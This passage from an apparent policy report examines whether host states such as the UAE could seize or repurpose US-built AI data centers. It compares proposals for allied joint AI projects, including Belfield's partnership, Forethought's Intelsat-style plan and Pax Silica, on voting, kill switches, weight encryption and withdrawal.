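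Followers have the advantage of being able to copy leaders by reading papers, hiring people who have done the work before, or training on a leading model's answers. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. Denain and Wu expected copying to let followers use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

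Copying is also cheap by Gulf standards. MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Even the low estimate of the first phase's annual rent would cover either budget several times over. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites higher projections for frontier models, at $1 billion to $3 billion each by late 2027. The UAE could afford that too, but it would have more trouble finding the people to do the work.

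The UAE could avoid most of this work by adapting an open-weight model. *Thomson* (2026) describes a "sovereign" model that its developers made by training existing models further. The larger version took about 4.6 × 10²³ operations, or 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, so a thousand of those chips could do this training in under four days. An earlier step, which changed the original models' values, needed about a thousandth as much compute.

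That is around 3,400 times less than the 90-day run on the first phase. A host that wanted only an adapted model would have no reason to fight Washington over OpenAI's cluster, because it could do the work on a small part of almost any data center.

### Who could attempt a rival project

The UAE has the most suitable cluster and some experience training large models. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, and the following year Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* named the institute and Meta as the developers of the largest downloadable models. Falcon has 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The first phase of Stargate UAE could in theory repeat that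 training in about five hours, so Falcon is not much preparation for a run that fills the site for three months. G42 and an Abu Dhabi university built K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model, from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

Saudi Arabia is further behind in models but plans to acquire many chips. Humain launched an Arabic chatbot in 2025 using ALLaM, a model with 34 billion parameters. Powers reports that Humain may buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, though some may go to sites in the United States. Since OpenAI has no Stargate site in Saudi Arabia, a takeover would give the kingdom more reason to build a national model but would not give it any new machines.

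France has the best developer of the four, Mistral. In the spring of 2026, its Medium 3.5 model scored 77.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 80.6 percent for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Mistral has the researchers the UAE needs, and the UAE will have many more chips than Mistral used for Large 3. The two countries are already planning a joint data center costing more than $30 billion, with money from MGX. Together, Mistral's team and a gigawatt of Emirati chips would make a more serious competitor than either country alone.

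South Korea has capable AI companies, but its government wants them to build national models from scratch. In the government's competition to develop these models, SK Telecom built one with 519 billion parameters. In January 2026 the government eliminated Naver, one of the country's best-known AI developers, because its model used a component from Qwen. The requirement builds local skill, but it prevents companies from building on foreign models, which would be the fastest way to catch up after a sudden loss of American ones.

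Any of the four could start from open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Mistral. They could even use OpenAI's open-weight models, because a takeover wouldn't delete copies already downloaded. All four seem well able to build a national model good enough for ministries and schools. None seems able to match the leading American models on its own within two years, though France with Emirati chips would have the best chance of getting close.

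### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why host governments often gain power over foreign companies with time. Before a company digs a mine, it can go to another country, so the government offers good terms. Once the company has paid for the mine, it can't move it, so the first bargain becomes obsolete and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or even expropriate the mine. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, call this the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

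On data centers, Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that it is easier to regulate and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into the country than with one that serves it from abroad. Google has made such an investment in Finland, where it has paid for both buildings and machines.

Vernon's argument that a host state gains leverage once a foreign company has sunk capital there doesn't fit OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. If G42 owns the buildings and the chips, most of the sunk capital is Emirati, and OpenAI is a tenant that can leave. G42 would then have $7.6 billion tied up in a site designed for one customer. By Vernon's argument, the UAE would have more leverage if Oracle had bought the chips. In Norway, the sunk capital belongs mainly to Nscale and its lenders, so if the Norwegian government tried to put pressure on Washington, it would hurt them first.

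Chips also lose value much faster than mines. Epoch AI projects that the first phase of Stargate UAE would have about 1,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, at roughly $30,000 each. The other 800 megawatts, due about a year later, would have 2,210 per megawatt, at about $17,000 each. The first chips would still work, but a new site could do the same computing with much less money and power.

In India, bargaining power between foreign manufacturers and the government shifted over about fifteen years after the government passed restrictive laws. Most of the chips in Abu Dhabi will be scrapped well before fifteen years have passed.

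The UAE also wants the 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE and 4 gigawatts of the wider campus that are still to come, and a government that mistreats one investor usually finds it harder to attract the next. The supplier has the advantage in negotiating each new shipment of chips, so the host's position is strongest when it has just received a large shipment and doesn't expect another. If Washington announced that it was giving up on overseas sites, the UAE would lose one of its main reasons to treat OpenAI well.

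### Short and long crises

US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lasted 18 days in June 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). In a crisis that short, a host could switch the cluster off, demand better terms or keep running a local copy of a model, but it would not have time to train a new one. Withholding capacity would do the most damage in the first weeks, before OpenAI could move its customers elsewhere. China's leverage over Nexperia's customers was also greatest at the start.

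After a few months, the threat would be much weaker because OpenAI would have replaced the machines and G42 would still be losing rent. The host would then do better to settle or find another tenant. Bargaining seems the more likely course as long as Washington offers models the host wants and the host hopes for more chips. The UAE meets both conditions today, and so would most of OpenAI's other prospective hosts.

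A rival project becomes more likely if Washington cuts off access to the best US models indefinitely and the host has nothing left to bargain for. But the host would have to start early. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a cluster that could match today's largest run could supply only a fifth of the compute needed to match the largest run in a year, and a twenty-fifth in two years. A ministry would still be better off with a late model than with none.

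A long crisis would also give other suppliers time to improve. If Chinese companies can fill gigawatt-scale sites in a few years, as the Middle East Institute thinks possible, a host that Washington had cut off could replace its aging Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Washington would then lose a customer for every later generation of American chips, in a dispute over a cluster that added about five days to US progress.

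## Designs for a joint allied project

A host state with a share in the American project would have less reason to withhold its cluster or train a rival model on it. Several writers have proposed giving partner states such a share. Their designs range from a jointly funded cluster in the United States to a treaty organization with data centers in several countries, and they differ most in how much control the partners would have over the machines.

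### Belfield's partnership: one cluster in the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" to carry out the largest training runs. Its members would be the United States and friendly democracies such as the UK, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI would take part and could still profit. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks nationalization is very unlikely because of its cost and the legal and political opposition to it.

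The governments would pay for the cluster together. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot and build a bigger cluster if the pilot went well. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership, which would pass older ones on to users in member states. Private labs could then join the partnership or settle for smaller models.

Belfield's closest analogy is the F-35 fighter program, which allies joined at one of three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid and affected how much technology it received and when its aircraft arrived. He considers giving members votes, either equally or in proportion to their funding, but thinks this could cause gridlock or leave the US outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting the other members, who could object or leave.

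The main cluster would be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Belfield considers spreading it over several countries, but cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. A scattered cluster would also be harder to protect, and other governments would find it harder to check for secret training runs.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including legitimacy. It ranks second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. He expects it to be more legitimate because several elected governments would be accountable for it and their countries would debate it in public. He also thinks adversaries would be less afraid of a surprise attack, since the US would have trouble secretly persuading its allies to join one.

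The argument about surprise attacks is stronger than the one about legitimacy. British voters could remove a government that had helped pay for the cluster, but the next government would have no vote on how Washington used it. Its main protection would be the right to leave, which would weaken once Britain had paid for part of a cluster in Texas. The United States would then be the host of a sunk foreign investment, so Vernon's obsolescing bargain would favor Washington. The Netherlands could still withhold the chipmaking machines that only its company ASML can supply.

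Sharing costs is also a weaker reason to include allies than it was in 2024. Belfield thought that a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be an investment that could ruin even the largest firms if it failed. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 2026 spending on clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion.

### How Intelsat shared votes

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead prefers Intelsat as a precedent. Intelsat was an international organization that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

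Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that each Intelsat member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent, partly because long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam also counted. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5 percent, so it always had a veto.

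However, the United States could not make fourteen kinds of important decision alone, because they required its votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so it needed at least some European votes. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra share required fell to 8.5 percent for some decisions, including budgets and launches. The three non-European allies could then supply the missing votes, so Europe could not block a launch forever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

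The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and ended COMSAT's management after a transition. By then the United States had the working global system it most wanted, which was finished in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing.

The main problem with shared data centers abroad is that a host government could shut one down and take computing power from everyone. Intelsat avoided this problem because its most valuable shared equipment was in orbit, where there was no host state. Members could own the earth stations on their territory, but a government that shut down its own station would mostly have cut off its own service.

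### What the AI version changes

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought proposes a project with a structure adapted from Intelsat's, and presents the plan as a work in progress. The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes China might also join. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build the models.

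The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy shares, but without voting rights. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

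The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the second condition. This could let Washington make major decisions alone, including amending the treaty. If all the shares count, Washington would need another 14.7 percent of the votes for a major decision, almost as much as the other founders hold together. But the 23 percent block might not count while it was unsold or if companies bought it. The American share of the remaining votes would then be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 percent, just above the 66.7 percent needed. Requiring six founders to agree would prevent this.

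The biggest change from Belfield's design is the location of the machines. Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centers once they have produced AGI.

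An equal split would be hard to achieve soon. Only 10 to 20 percent of non-Chinese compute is outside the United States, and some of that is in countries that would not be founders. If the project matched every foreign chip with an American one, it could use at most 20 to 40 percent of the non-Chinese total. Building more sites abroad would take years.

Neither Norway nor the UAE is on the list of founders, so neither could host the project's data centers. They could buy shares as ordinary members, which would also let them buy advanced chips. Or they could stay outside and promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. The limit is less than two-thirds of the computation the first phase of Stargate UAE could do in 90 days, so it would rule out using the whole site for a rival training run. In return for accepting the limit, they would get access to some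 of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

### Coalitions without a common project

The "compute coalition" that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would be an informal network of democracies. Companies would keep their own sites, and governments would help them build more. Members might speed up reviews of one another's investments, collaborate on AI safety research and give one another easier access to advanced chips. The United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, so the coalition would have far more room to build data centers.

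This plan covers where companies build but barely covers what would happen if a government took over one of them. If the US government bought OpenAI, the company would still be a tenant or a customer of a cloud company. The faster investment reviews might help, but Britain could reasonably insist that it had agreed to them only for private companies.

The US State Department already has a coalition of roughly this kind, Pax Silica, which aims to secure AI supply chains. It began in December 2025, when seven countries signed a declaration. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Norway, the UAE and the UK are members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

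Neither document contains terms for sharing compute, and their promises are less firm than the one Belgium received in return for the Congo's uranium. In the declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), describes the declaration as non-binding. The later *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the signatories intend to work together to "expand access to AI compute", but it doesn't give an amount or a date. Neither text covers joint ownership, shutdowns or withdrawal.

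The 35 countries signed the AI statement in June 2026, the same month as the US restrictions on Claude Fable 5. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) reported that nothing in the statement would have entitled a signatory to keep using the model once Anthropic disabled access.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but notes complaints that it is unfocused, centered on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy expert quoted by CEPA, objects that the US government asks its partners to coordinate export controls while letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee.

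### The designs compared

Pax Silica has no terms on most of these points, so the table covers only the other three designs.

| | Belfield's partnership | Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | The coalition of Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns foreign sites | Not specified; public or private bodies with a license could run the models there | Apparently the project, for its own data centers | Companies and their investors, as now |
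| Who may shut them down | Not specified; presumably the operator or host state | The leaders of all founding members, plus the host in practice | The owner or the host state |
| Where the weights are | In the United States, with possible copies at licensed bodies abroad | In encrypted parts, one for each founder | Wherever the developer puts them |
| How members gain access | Online, or through a licensed body in their own country | Through the project's products, with votes, profits and the right to buy advanced chips | By buying services, with easier access to chips |
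| What happens when a member leaves | It may leave, but there are no terms for its money or its copy of the model | The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause | There is no membership to end, but it could lose easier access to chips |

All three designs are weakest on the issue in the last row. If Canada left Belfield's partnership after a licensed Canadian company had received the weights, Washington would want the copy deleted, and Canada would want to keep what it had paid for. In Forethought's plan, a founder that left could refuse to return its part of the weights. The other eight could still decrypt the model if any six parts are enough, but they would lose a data center.

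### Objections and replies

**Slower decisions.** Forethought worries that an international project would be bureaucratic and could fall behind competitors. Its main answer is to give the United States a majority, so that most decisions need only one government's approval. Intelsat also shows that a small group can move quickly. Its founders signed their agreement two years after the American law that started the process, and launched a satellite eight months later. But they had no serious rival, and the Soviet system didn't start until 1971. At the current pace of AI, two years of negotiation would be a long delay.

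A joint project could create more places to steal model weights. Belfield addresses this risk by putting the training cluster under American guard, and points out that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada and Australia. He acknowledges that Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, spied on the Manhattan Project, but notes that several Americans did too. The risk of theft in his design rises once licensed bodies abroad receive copies of the weights.

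Forethought's design has more sites to protect. Splitting the weights would help protect stored copies, but the weights have to be in usable form on the machines running the model. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought doubts that even a single project would be safer than several, because although spies would have fewer security systems to attack, they would try harder.

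Neither plan gives the allies strong protection against a US exit. The US largely abandoned the Quebec Agreement within three years, and Belfield's partnership would give the allies no way to stop it from doing the same. Forethought's plan is at least a treaty, which the Senate would have to approve, but under American law a later act of Congress can override a treaty.

The kill switches are therefore more important than the legal text. American engineers could probably bypass a switch in a building that American soldiers controlled. A switch inside the chips would be harder to defeat. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop without regular approval from an outside party, and others that would start a training run only if every party agreed. He suggests these chips mainly to discourage smuggling and says they would take time to develop. Such chips would also let New Zealand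 stop a project funded mostly by the United States, which Congress might find hard to accept.

Even reliable switches would cover only the project's machines. If American officials kept a usable copy of the weights, they could run the model on the much larger number of American chips outside the project.

**Concentrated power.** Forethought tentatively concludes in a 2024 paper that merging the Western labs would do more harm than good. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose misconduct, and it would be closer to the president than several companies would. Forethought also asks what would stop the project from ignoring its own checks once it became very powerful.

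The 2026 plan argues that several democracies would demand checks on one another and would be less likely than one country to slide into dictatorship. This is a good reason to prefer an allied project to an American one, but a weaker reason to prefer it to several regulated companies. The other founding countries would rely for protection on kill switches and encryption that might not work.

The 2024 paper suggests a more modest version, in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests. The project would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. The paper also rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable. For example, the market could support a second project if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train.

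### Which designs deal with foreign capacity

Belfield's proposed partnership would train frontier models in the United States and use foreign sites to run them for customers. Licensed copies of the models would still give a host country such as Britain some protection against American export controls. Belfield also proposes a separate agreement under which members would refuse to sell advanced chips to any country that let developers avoid the rules. This would limit new clusters abroad but would not remove chips already there.

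The Carnegie coalition would include existing data centers in partner countries and add more, but it would not give the US government or the host country any new rights over a site after a takeover. Pax Silica doesn't settle those rights either.

Forethought's plan is the only one that would make governments joint owners of machines abroad and give them rules for controlling those machines. But this would apply mainly to sites that don't exist yet, in the project's founding countries. Adding Norway as a founder would be fairly easy, since it is a democracy and a NATO ally. The UAE is neither, and OpenAI's first large foreign cluster is due to open there.
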